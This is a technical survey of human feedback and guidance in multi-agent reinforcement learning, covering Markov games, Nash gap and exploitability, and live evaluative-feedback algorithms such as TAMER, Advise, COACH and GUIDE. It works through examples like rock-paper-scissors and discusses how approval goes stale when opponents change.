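# Human feedback and guidance in multi-agent reinforcement learning

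## Learning agents, games and the ways a person can guide them

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring high total reward. In multi-agent RL, several agents learn in a shared environment, as teammates, as rivals, or with interests that partly overlap. People can guide this learning by rating what an agent does, designing the rewards it learns from, saying which of two recorded games went better, showing the agent how to play, forbidding some of its actions, or stopping it.

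Nearly all of these methods were first developed for a single agent learning alone. Chung, Luo and colleagues (2020) made this criticism in *Battlesnake Challenge*, which turned a multiplayer snake game into a test bed for guided agents. In *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) still found relatively little research on interactive guidance for several agents at once. They wrote that most multi-agent methods either optimise a predefined numerical objective or learn from demonstrations that people supplied beforehand. The gap is most troublesome when agents compete, because the value of an action then depends on an opponent that may also be learning.

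### One agent learning alone

The standard model of a single learning agent is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position on a board or the current frame of a video game, and the agent picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's objective is to maximize the expected sum of future rewards, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ so that later rewards count for less. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action, possibly at random, in each state.

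Three quantities built on these come up constantly in work on human feedback, and Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, set them out together. The value V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the same total if the agent first takes action a and only then goes back to its policy. The advantage is the difference:

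A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

So the advantage measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average in that state.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example with a three-cell corridor, where an agent earns a reward of 1 on entering the rightmost cell. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in place, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Under a policy that always steps right, the middle cell has a value of 0.976 and the left cell 0.857. Stepping left once from the middle cell and then resuming the policy has an action value of 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.857 + 0.2 × 0.976), or about 0.792, so the advantage of stepping left is about −0.18. The advantage of stepping right is exactly 0, because the policy already does that. The best available action can therefore have an advantage of 0, which matters for algorithms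 such as COACH that treat a person's approval as an estimate of the advantage.

A single agent always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that the agent takes the same action whenever it is in the same state, but such a policy may not exist once there is an opponent.

### Several agents in one game

The usual model for several learners is the Markov game, which *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) brought into RL. The agents share one environment with one state, but each has its own set of actions and its own reward function. The next state and every agent's reward depend on what all the agents do. The agents are a team if they share a single reward, the game is zero-sum if two agents' rewards always cancel, and all other games are general-sum. In this report, a competitive setting is a Markov game in which one agent's gain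 is wholly or largely another's loss.

According to Garrido-Merchán, if the other agents' policies stay fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process. It can then treat the others as part of the environment and use single-agent methods, and everything in the corridor example applies. If the others are also learning, the environment changes as the agent learns, and the guarantees of those methods no longer hold.

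Rock-paper-scissors is enough to show most of what goes wrong. It has one state and lasts one step. A win pays 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so the payoffs to the agent look like this:

| Agent's move | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The best reply to a given opponent is the policy that earns the most against it. In rock-paper-scissors, paper is the best reply to "always rock", and scissors is the best reply to "always paper". Littman points out that an opponent can consistently defeat any deterministic policy in this game. Choosing each move at random with probability one third guarantees an average payoff of 0 whatever the opponent does, and no policy guarantees more. When both players do this, they are at a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which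 no agent gains by changing its own policy alone.

Much of competitive RL relies on self-play. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define this as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself, and they list Go, chess, poker and several video games among its successes. Self-play gives an agent an opponent of about the right strength at every stage, but it doesn't by itself produce an equilibrium. An agent that starts with rock and keeps switching to the best reply to its latest self will move to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but the last may be no better than the first. Garrido-Merchán notes that in zero-sum games whose only equilibrium is mixed, naive self-play circles the equilibrium in this way, and only the average over training converges.

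Win rates can't detect this, so researchers measure how much an agent could gain by deviating. The usual quantity is the Nash gap. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a sum over players:

Nash gap(π) = Σᵢ [Vᵢ(best reply to π₋ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π)]

Here π is the set of all players' policies, π₋ᵢ is every policy except player i's, and Vᵢ is player i's expected total reward. Each bracketed term is the amount one player could gain by switching to its best response while the others keep their policies fixed. The sum is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

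When a player who always plays paper meets one who always plays rock, the paper player wins every round and earns 1, the maximum, so it can't gain by switching. The rock player earns −1 and could earn 1 by switching to scissors, a gain of 2, so the Nash gap is 2. If both players always play rock, they draw every round, and each could gain 1 by switching to paper. Their Nash gap is also 2, so by this measure both pairs are equally far from equilibrium.

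A policy's exploitability is how much more it loses than equilibrium play when each faces the opponent best suited to beat it. In rock-paper-scissors, "always paper" loses 1 per round to scissors, while equilibrium play breaks even. Its exploitability is therefore 1, as is that of "always rock". In a two-player zero-sum game, the two players' exploitabilities add up to the Nash gap.

Papers use these names inconsistently, which makes their numbers harder to compare. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls the Nash gap "NashConv" and gives "exploitability" as another name for it in two-player games. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) instead divides the sum by the number of players, as does *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The pair of paper and rock scores 2 as a sum and 1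 as an average.

### Where people come in

One way to sort human guidance is by the person's role. Chung and colleagues mention feedback, teachers and overseers, and *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) makes much the same division based on who is in control. A teacher shows or tells the agent what to do, and has full control while demonstrating. An evaluator judges what the agent did and leaves the agent in control. An overseer lets the agent act but can step in, so the two share control.

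People who design rewards fit this scheme a little awkwardly, since they may never watch the agent. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) counts any advice that supplements, improves or creates a reward function as evaluative. It makes sense to follow that definition and treat reward designers as evaluators who decide how to score behaviour before the agent acts.

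The other way to sort guidance is by where it enters the learning process. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a program that sits between the agent and its environment and controls everything that passes between them. Three things pass: the state goes to the agent, the agent's action goes back, and the reward goes to the agent. A person can alter any of them, alone or in combination. Changing the state might mean hiding confusing features or letting the agent practise in a simulator. Changing the action means blocking or replacing it. Changing the reward covers both live ratings and rewards designed in advance. The appeal of the scheme is that the person needs no knowledge of how the agent learns. (Abel and colleagues didn't use live people in their experiments. They had someone who knew the task write a program to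 give the advice, because a person in the loop means a great deal of work and slow training. Such simulated teachers are very common in this field.)

A person can also guide an agent outside those three channels, by playing or comparing recorded games that are then used as training data. An agent can copy recorded play by learning to predict which action the person took in each state. Comparisons can instead be used to train a reward model, a function that predicts the reward implied by human feedback, and the agent then learns from the predicted rewards.

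| Form of guidance | Role | Where it enters | What the person has to be able to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluative feedback: signals of how good recent behaviour was | Evaluator | Reward | Judge play as it happens |
| Reward shaping: a designed reward on top of the task's own | Evaluator | Reward | Put numbers on events in advance |
| Preference feedback: which of two pieces of behaviour is better | Evaluator | Training data, then reward | Tell the better recording from the worse |
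| Demonstration | Teacher | Training data | Play the game well |
| Selecting or simplifying what the agent sees | Teacher | State | Know which features matter |
| Action masking: removing forbidden actions during training | Overseer | Action | Know which moves are never worth making |
| Action overwriting: replacing a trained agent's action by rule | Overseer | Action | Know that, and know a better move |
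| Interruption | Overseer | Action | Spot danger in time |

These kinds of guidance overlap. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) observe in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that blocking an action amounts to very strong negative feedback. This is literally true in the scheme of Abel and colleagues, where an agent whose move is blocked stays where it was and receives a low reward, and cannot tell whether the environment or a human was responsible.

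*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and identifies nine dimensions along which feedback varies. Three concern the person: whether they intend to evaluate, instruct or describe (or intend nothing, as with a grimace), whether they express the feedback explicitly or implicitly, and whether they volunteer it or respond to a query. Three concern what the feedback is about: whether it addresses one piece of behaviour or compares several, whether it applies to whole instances or particular features, and whether it refers to things that happened or things that might. The other three are the period of time the feedback covers, the number of options the person chooses from, and whether there are other sources of reward.

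Familiar forms of feedback differ in what a person judges and when. Someone giving live ratings judges each short stretch of play on its own as they watch, usually by choosing from two or three options. They need to follow the game at speed but don't need to play it well. The 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues compares this person to a sports coach, who can help an athlete without being able to perform at the athlete's level. Someone comparing two recordings judges one against the other and can wait for the outcome before deciding.

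A demonstrator has a much harder job. Metz and colleagues class demonstrations as hypothetical, because the person has to imagine a course of play that the agent never produced and choose it from a practically unlimited set. Someone who writes a rule ("never turn back on your own body") uses features to describe situations that may not have come up yet, which takes foresight more than reflexes. Metz and colleagues also treat effort as a separate quality of feedback. Explicit demonstrations and descriptions generally take more concentration than quick reactions, and volunteering feedback takes more attention than answering a query, since the person has to notice when it would help. The expertise needed also varies, from tasks almost anyone can judge to those that require rare knowledge or skill.

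### What competition adds

None of the nine dimensions concerns an opponent, which is reasonable for a framework meant to cover household robots and chatbots. But this leaves four questions open for any form of guidance used in a competitive game: whether a judgement stays true when the opponent changes, whether the person has seen the moves the opponent could have made, whose interests the feedback serves, and what counts as improvement.

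Suppose a person watches an agent play paper against an opponent that favours rock, and approves. If the opponent plays rock with probability p and scissors with probability q, the expected payoff of paper is p − q, so the approval is right as long as p is larger. If the opponent then shifts towards scissors until q exceeds p, the stored approval pushes the agent towards losing, although the state and the agent's action have not changed. In the formal part of Metz and colleagues' framework, the true reward that feedback should help to recover is a function of the state and the agent's action. Rock-paper-scissors has such a function only if the opponent's strategy is fixed.

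A milder version of this problem exists with one agent, where praise can go out of date because the agent has improved. According to the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, COACH assumes for this reason that people's feedback depends on the agent's current policy. In a game, feedback can also go out of date because the opponent's policy has changed, and the person may not notice. Garrido-Merchán makes a similar point about an agent's stored experience, which comes from a combination of policies that no longer exists.

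Some judgements about an agent's actions hold whatever its opponents do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs Garrido-Merchán uses, a player facing a cooperator gets 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating, and a player facing a defector gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defecting therefore gives the higher payoff against any opponent. Likewise, a snake that steers into a wall dies whoever else is on the board. For each form of guidance, it matters how much of what people tell the agent holds against every opponent and how much is advice about beating a particular one.

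The question about unseen moves is easiest to understand in rock-paper-scissors without scissors. Paper still beats rock, so both players should play paper. Suppose a person or a learning algorithm doesn't know the rules and has recordings of only rock against rock and paper against paper, which are all draws. The recordings include the equilibrium, paper against paper, but they would look the same if rock beat paper. A learner that guesses wrong will choose rock for both players, with a Nash gap of 2. To tell the two games apart, it needs a single round in which one player keeps to the equilibrium and the other deviates, which here means paper against rock.

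Zhang and colleagues prove the general result in their work on preference data. A single agent can learn a good policy from a data set that covers the optimal policy well, but with several agents, covering only a Nash equilibrium is not enough. The data set is enough if it also covers all unilateral deviations, in which one player departs from the equilibrium while the others keep to it. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) describes this condition, called unilateral coverage, as necessary and sufficient for any meaningful guarantee in both zero-sum and general-sum games.

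These theorems are about data sets, not people, but the labels in such a data set come from somebody's judgement of what they watched. A person who rates only observed behaviour rates only what the current players happen to do. In rock-paper-scissors, recordings of equilibrium play contain all nine pairings because the equilibrium uses every move. In a game where good players don't use most of the moves, recordings of their play omit those moves too. This is an unexpected weakness of expert demonstrations, and it means that watching bad play has some value.

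When a person rates the behavior of several agents, they need to know whose interests the rating serves, which is in little doubt with one agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. A person rating for the defector should prefer the second outcome, while a person rating for the pair should prefer the first because its total is 6 rather than 5, so two honest raters can disagree about which game was better. Zhang and colleagues deal with this in their preference model by attaching a separate label for each player to every pair of recordings. A two-player zero-sum game would need only one label, because one player's preference is the reverse of the other's.

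Madison and colleagues report that most existing methods either learn from a single person or treat feedback from many people as though it came from one. Pooling feedback this way can fail badly in a competitive game. If two spectators back opposite sides and each rates a recording by their own side's payoff, their ratings cancel out when pooled, leaving no signal.

That leaves the matter of improvement, where the most instructive experiment is still Littman's. The game was a simplified soccer for two players on a 4 × 5 grid, with five actions: four directions and standing still. Littman trained two policies with Q-learning, a standard single-agent method that estimates action values and ignores what the opponent chose. Two others learned with minimax-Q, a variant that keeps an estimate for every pair of moves and picks the mixture with the best worst case. One policy of each kind learned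 against a random player and one against another learner like itself, for a million steps each. Littman then tested all four against the random player and against a hand-written one. Finally he froze each policy and trained a fresh challenger specifically to beat it. The figures are percentages of completed games won:

| Policy | Against random play | Against the hand-written player | Against its own challenger |
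| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning, trained against random play | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0 |
| Q-learning, trained against Q-learning | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0 |
| Minimax-Q, trained against random play | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |

The second policy did best against both fixed opponents but didn't win a single game against its challenger. Littman explains that Q-learning looks for deterministic policies, and in this game, as in rock-paper-scissors, every deterministic attack has a perfect defence. The policy did well against the hand-written player because it had, by luck, learned a defence that suited that opponent. The minimax policies were much harder to exploit, though they weren't optimal either, since an optimal policy would have broken even against any challenger.

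Reporting that a competitive learner wins more after human guidance can mislead in the same way. As Garrido-Merchán points out, a win rate against training opponents depends on those opponents as well as on the policy. For zero-sum games, the appropriate measure is exploitability. A computer can calculate it exactly in small games. In large ones, the experimenter has to train a challenger, as Littman did, and a weak challenger makes the policy look safer than it is.

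## Approval and disapproval given while the agent acts

Evaluative feedback is easy to give. A person watches the agent and presses one key for good and another for bad. The learning program receives only a number and a time, so its designer has to decide what the number means. If a trainer presses "good" after an agent plays paper in rock-paper-scissors, they may mean that paper has earned a reward, that it will turn out well in the long run, that it is the correct move here, or only that it is better than what the agent usually does. Researchers have built algorithms on all four meanings. The choice affects what the agent learns and how quickly, and when there is an opponent, it also affects how long old approval keeps misleading the agent after the opponent has changed.

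### Four meanings of "good"

The simplest algorithms treat the signal, f, as a reward. The agent tries to collect as much approval as it can over time, and any standard method will do. With Q-learning, the update after taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [f + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. If the task has its own reward, the program adds f to it. The 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues describes an early system of this kind, in which a press counted as +0.5 or −0.5 and no press counted as 0. The system learned useful policies when the feedback was consistent and worse ones when it wasn't.

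People praise progress, so an agent that adds up praise may do better by never finishing. If the trainer in the three-cell corridor, now without slips, gives 1 for each step right and 0 for each step left, an agent that walks straight from the left cell to the goal collects 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 before the episode ends. An agent that paces between the left and middle cells collects 1 on every second step forever, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, so the trainer has taught it to pace. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, call this a positive reward cycle and cite earlier studies in which such cycles led to unintended behaviour.

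Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, had the agent predict the trainer's signal instead of accumulating it. (The name stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement.) The agent fits a function Ĥ(s, a) to the signals it has received so far, and then picks the action with the highest prediction:

a = argmax Ĥ(s, a)

The agent considers only the next signal, because the trainer is assumed to have already taken the future into account. Ĥ is therefore a kind of action value in which the trainer's foresight replaces a discounted sum. In the corridor, Ĥ is 1 for right and 0 for left, so the agent walks to the goal. In Tetris, Knox and Stone's agent learned to clear more than 50 lines on average by its third game, an order of magnitude faster than the best agents that learned without a trainer.

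A person's reactions lag behind the game, so the program also has to work out which action a signal was about. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, which replaced TAMER's linear model with a neural network, handle this with a weight in the training loss:

loss = w · [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

Here h is the trainer's signal, and w is the probability that the signal referred to this particular action. Warnell and colleagues assumed that the delay was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.2 and 4 seconds. Their agent acted about 20 times a second, so each key press was spread over about 76 actions. They also stored every signal and trained on all of them repeatedly, because people press keys much more slowly than a network can learn.

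Nine trainers tried this on the Atari game Bowling. Each played two games, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes and then trained an agent for 15. On average, the agents overtook their trainers after 7 minutes and an expert human player after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers. Two standard deep RL methods and the original TAMER learned nothing useful in 15 minutes. Bowling suits this approach unusually well because anyone can count fallen pins. The trainers tended to wait for the pins to fall before pressing a key, so they were grading outcomes as much as actions.

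Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, object to turning approval into a number at all. It is hard to say how large a reward "yes, that's right" should be, and sparse or mistaken signals don't meet the conditions for potential-based shaping, a form of bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged. Their algorithm, Advise, treats each signal as a label: this action was right, or it was wrong. Let C be the probability that a label is correct, and let Δ be the number of "right" labels an action has received in a state minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is right is then

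P = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If the trainer is right 80% of the time and the action has two more approvals than disapprovals, the probability that the action is correct is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. With one more approval than disapproval it is 80%, and with equal numbers it is 50%. Only the difference matters, so ten approvals and eight disapprovals count the same as two approvals and no disapprovals.

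That formula treats each action separately. Griffith and colleagues also assume that the trainer considers only one action correct in each state, so evidence for one action is evidence against the others. If paper has two more approvals than disapprovals and rock and scissors have no feedback, the weights for paper, rock and scissors are 0.64, 0.04 and 0.04, and paper's share falls to 89%. The agent multiplies these shares by the probabilities it has learned from its own experience, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If experience alone gives paper 20% and the other two moves 40% each, the combined policy plays paper 80% of the time.

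Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated teacher so they could control how often it gave labels and how often they were wrong. They compared Advise with three methods that convert labels into numbers, and measured each method's gain over an unaided learner as a share of the maximum possible reward. With constant and perfect labels, Advise gained 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the best of the other methods gained 0.58 and 0.16. When only 55% of the labels were correct, Advise did about as well in Pac-Man as the unaided learner, and the other three did worse. But when half the actions were labeled and 80% of the labels were correct, one of the other methods beat Advise in Pac-Man, 0.25 to 0.13. The experimenters also gave Advise the true value of C, an advantage it wouldn't have with a real trainer. *Policy Shaping in Continuous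 State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, later extended the method to large state spaces, again in simulation.

MacGlashan and colleagues take "good" to mean "better than what you usually do", which is the advantage of the action under the agent's current policy. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the signal to change the policy directly:

change in θ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

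The policy π depends on adjustable numbers θ, and moving them in the direction of the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) makes action a more likely in state s. Approval moves the policy towards the action, disapproval moves it away, and silence leaves it unchanged. Standard algorithms use the same update with an estimated advantage in place of the feedback f. If people's signals equal the advantage on average, COACH is guaranteed to converge to a local optimum, as those algorithms are.

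Suppose an agent gives each move in rock-paper-scissors a score and plays it with probability proportional to the exponential of that score. If α is 0.5 and all three moves are equally likely, approving paper once raises its probability from 33% to 45%. If the agent already plays paper 95% of the time, the same approval raises the probability only to 95.2%.

### How trainers grade

TAMER and Advise both assume that a trainer's opinion of an action doesn't depend on the agent's recent behavior. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption by asking people online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After each step, people set a slider between −50 and 50, with labels such as scolding and treats.

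The dog wasn't learning anything, because the researchers had scripted all three of its walks. On the first two, some people saw a bad dog that went straight through the green squares, some saw an alright dog that avoided them by a detour, and some saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. On the last walk, every dog took the detour. These were the ratings for its first step:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
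| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised a step if they had seen the dog do worse before, and disapproved of the same step in the same place if they hadn't. This is hard to reconcile with TAMER or Advise, and it doesn't fit COACH perfectly either. An alright dog that takes its usual detour is following its policy exactly, so the advantage of the step is 0, but people rated it at −18.3. Under COACH, they should also have been harshest on the good dog, whose behaviour had got worse, but their ratings of the good and alright dogs did not differ significantly. The experiment shows that people grade partly on improvement, but not that they report advantages.

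The amount of feedback also changes. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note that people in earlier TAMER studies gave a lot of feedback at first and very little later. COACH would predict this decline, since the advantage of a good action shrinks to 0 as the agent adopts it, but MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that the trainers may simply have been tired. According to the 2021 survey, some trainers mainly reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, while others mainly punish. Silence can mean approval or disapproval, depending on the instructions the trainers received.

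These differences matter for robots. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a small wheeled robot with a camera to do five things, such as following a ball, or going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. COACH learned each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts, and it kept forgetting things. In one test, the trainer taught the robot to stay put near the ball with a burst of rapid presses, which added up to a large signal. A single press later on, meant as encouragement, was much smaller than the total TAMER had learned to expect. It lowered the prediction for staying put, and the robot drove off. With COACH, any approval strengthens the behaviour. (One of the researchers did all the training, so this says little about how ordinary users would fare.)

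An algorithm that copes with several grading styles would be useful, since nobody can be sure how a trainer will grade. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) compares algorithms under three kinds of simulated feedback: the task's reward for the latest step, a 1 or 0 for whether the action matched the trainer's own policy, and the exact advantage.

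They first found a flaw in COACH, which ignores the discount factor. In their example, going left pays 4 and then 10, while going right pays 10 at once. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is the better choice only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH behaves as though γ were 1 and goes left regardless. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ. They proved that it converges under all three kinds of feedback, though possibly only to a local optimum or a saddle point. They then ran E-COACH, TAMER and Q-learning on a 10 × 10 grid, ten times each for 150 episodes:

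| Feedback | TAMER | E-COACH | Q-learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for the latest step | Did badly, because it doesn't look ahead | Did well, with a proof | Did well, with a proof |
| Match with the trainer's policy | Did well | Did well, with a proof | Did well, with a proof |
| Advantage | Had difficulty | Did well, with a proof | Did well, without a proof |

TAMER's difficulty with advantages may be particular to this grid, since Shah and colleagues mention other experiments in which it handled them. The proofs for matching the trainer's policy also assume that the signals are summed over an endless run of steps. An agent that always does what the trainer wants then earns 1 + γ + γ² + ..., and every departure removes a term from that sum. This no longer holds if the episode ends at the goal, and the pacing agent in the corridor is a counterexample.

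### Fifty trainers and a hider that doesn't learn

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) note in *GUIDE* that most studies of live feedback have fewer than ten trainers, often including the designers themselves. They recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithms or the tasks. Instead of pressing keys, people moved a mouse pointer over a scale while they watched, which gave the agent a graded signal at every step. The program shifted the signals back in time to allow for reactions, by 2 seconds in one task and 1 second in the other two. It then used them as a reward, added to the task's own.

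Each person gave feedback for 10 minutes while a second neural network learned to predict it from the state and the agent's action. The agent then trained for another 10 minutes on the network's predictions instead of the person's feedback.

Zhang and colleagues tested GUIDE on three tasks against DDPG, the standard RL algorithm it builds on, and a version of Deep TAMER that they had adapted to continuous actions. One task was a version of Bowling. In Find Treasure, the agent had 15 seconds per attempt to reach a treasure in a maze it could only partly see, earning 10 points for success and losing one at every step. In 1v1 Hide-and-Seek, it had to catch another agent in a maze under the same rules.

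In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well, with GUIDE slightly ahead of DDPG. In the two maze tasks, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percent higher than DDPG's, and it reached DDPG's level in half the training time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE beat Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. Some of the gain probably came from exploration, since the guided agents in Find Treasure were searching the maze faster after two minutes of feedback. Agents trained by the 15 people who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests did better than average, and trainers with quicker reflexes tended to get better results in Hide-and-Seek.

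This is good evidence that ordinary people can help an agent in 10 minutes, but weaker evidence about the learned stand-in. Zhang and colleagues checked the stand-in's predictions on new recordings. During the second 10 minutes, however, the agent was also still learning from the task's own reward, and the comparisons don't separate the effect of that reward from the effect of the stand-in. They also trained agents on a dense reward written by experts, which they treat as an upper limit for GUIDE. In these mazes, then, the trainers were a substitute for a reward function that somebody could have programmed.

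In Hide-and-Seek, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a multi-agent task, only the seeker was learning. The hider followed a fixed rule to avoid obstacles, turn back at walls, and move away if the seeker came within a certain range. To the seeker, the hider is therefore part of the environment, and the task is a single-agent problem with a moving target. Because the hider's rule never changed, whatever a trainer learned early on about what worked against it would remain true throughout training.

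### One trainer and two learners

Verma and Acar, in *Learning to Cooperate with Human Evaluative Feedback and Demonstrations* (2022), did have two agents learning at once, although as partners. In their game, Space Cannons, two cannons at the bottom of the screen fire continuously at spaceships coming down from the top, and the agents only have to aim. A ship takes 160 hits to destroy, which is nearly impossible for one cannon. The reward for destroying a ship depends on how evenly the agents shared the work:

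reward to agent i = 20 × (1 − |c₁ − c₂|) × cᵢ

Here c₁ and c₂ are the agents' shares of the hits. If each lands half, both get 10. If the split is three to one, they get 7.5 and 2.5. An agent that destroys a ship alone gets nothing. Each agent learned by deep Q-learning, which is Q-learning with a neural network, and neither had a special mechanism for dealing with a partner.

A volunteer pressed a key whenever the two agents seemed to be cooperating, which added 1 to the reward. There was no key for disapproval. Verma and Acar slowed the game down so that the volunteer could keep up, paused it for 1.5 seconds after each kill so that praise for one kill wasn't credited to the next ship, and allowed breaks. The volunteer gave feedback for the first 60 of 150 games. The researchers saved the agents after every 10 games and let each saved pair continue without feedback, to compare the effects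 of different amounts of feedback from a single session.

Ten or 20 games of feedback made no visible difference. With 30 or more, the agents did better than unaided ones, and after 60 they earned almost twice as much. This is encouraging, but it rests on one volunteer, and the saved pairs all come from the same training run, so they aren't independent trials. The design also can't show whether disapproval would have helped, though it may well have. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (2022), a single agent that follows people's instructions learned more slowly when the program discarded negative signals.

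Verma and Acar also recorded 200,000 steps of two people playing the game together without talking. Agents that drew half their training data from these recordings and half from their own play did somewhat better than unaided agents, but the improvement was smaller than with live feedback. Agents that learned only from the recordings failed to cooperate at all. Verma and Acar suspect that the recordings left out too many of the situations that bad players get into.

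More recent work with several learners includes *M3HF* (2025), but in it a person gives written comments at most five times during training instead of reacting to each move. It also doesn't involve an opponent who benefits when the advice goes out of date.

### How approval goes stale

In rock-paper-scissors, a trainer is right to approve of paper only while the opponent plays rock more often than scissors. Suppose the opponent plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. Paper is then worth 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4 per round on average. If the opponent swaps its shares of rock and scissors, paper is worth −0.4 and the best move is rock, at +0.4. The approvals of paper in the agent's memory were correct when the trainer gave them, but they now favor a losing move.

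How much damage this does depends on how much past feedback the algorithm keeps, and Deep TAMER keeps all of it. Suppose the opponent switches after 10 minutes of a 15-minute session, and the trainer rates paper at its true average worth throughout. Two thirds of the stored signals are then +0.4 and one third are −0.4. The average is about +0.13, so paper still looks like a good move when the session ends. This average slightly understates the influence of new signals, because Deep TAMER makes one extra update on each as it arrives. If the trainer presses fewer keys as the session goes on, the error grows because there are fewer new signals to outweigh the old.

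Advise keeps a running count of approvals minus disapprovals. If the action "paper" has ten more approvals than disapprovals and C is 0.8, the odds that it is the right action are about a million to one. After the switch, a trainer who is right 80% of the time reduces that lead by an average of 0.6 per label, so the count takes about 17 more labels to return to zero.

The basic COACH update stores no feedback, which should help, but the policy still reflects old advice. With the scoring rule and step size used earlier, an agent that plays paper 95% of the time needs nearly thirty disapprovals in a row to drop to 50%, because the gradient is tiny when the policy is almost certain. GUIDE's learned stand-in for the trainer predicts approval from the state and the seeker's action, so if the hider learned a new tactic after the trainer had left, the network would keep predicting approval for a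 chase that no longer worked.

One remedy is to discount old feedback. Suppose the agent has received 100 signals about paper before the switch. If it takes a plain average, it needs another 100 to bring its estimate down to zero. If each new signal instead gets a weight of 10% and the running estimate keeps 90%, seven new signals are enough. However, the discounted estimate is noisier. If the trainer reports wins, draws and losses, its standard error is about 0.18, compared with 0.08 for the plain average of 100 signals. A trainer who presses a key every few seconds may not supply enough signals for an agent to discount old feedback this quickly.

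Griffith and colleagues discounted feedback over time in the three methods they compared with their own. The influence of feedback on an action rose by 1 with each signal and fell by 0.001 at every step without one, so that the agent's own experience would take over. The agent was the only learner, as the ghosts and cars in the games didn't learn.

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, have a more precise correction. Their Deep COACH trains an agent in the game Minecraft from 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback, and it reuses stored signals. To allow for changes in the agent since a signal arrived, it multiplies the update by a ratio:

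probability of the action under the current policy / probability under the policy at the time

If the agent played paper half the time then and still does, the ratio is 1 and the old approval counts in full. That is reasonable if only the agent can change, but wrong in the example above, because the opponent has changed and the ratio does not reflect that.

One could extend the ratio to the opponent. Suppose the trainer judges pairs of moves, so that paper earns +1 against rock, 0 against paper, and −1 against scissors. After the switch, rock is a third as common as before and scissors three times as common. Weighting the old signals accordingly gives 0.6 × ⅓ − 0.2 × 3 = −0.4, which is the correct new value. A model that predicts approval from both players' moves would achieve the same thing, since paper always beats rock. Littman's minimax-Q uses much the same idea.

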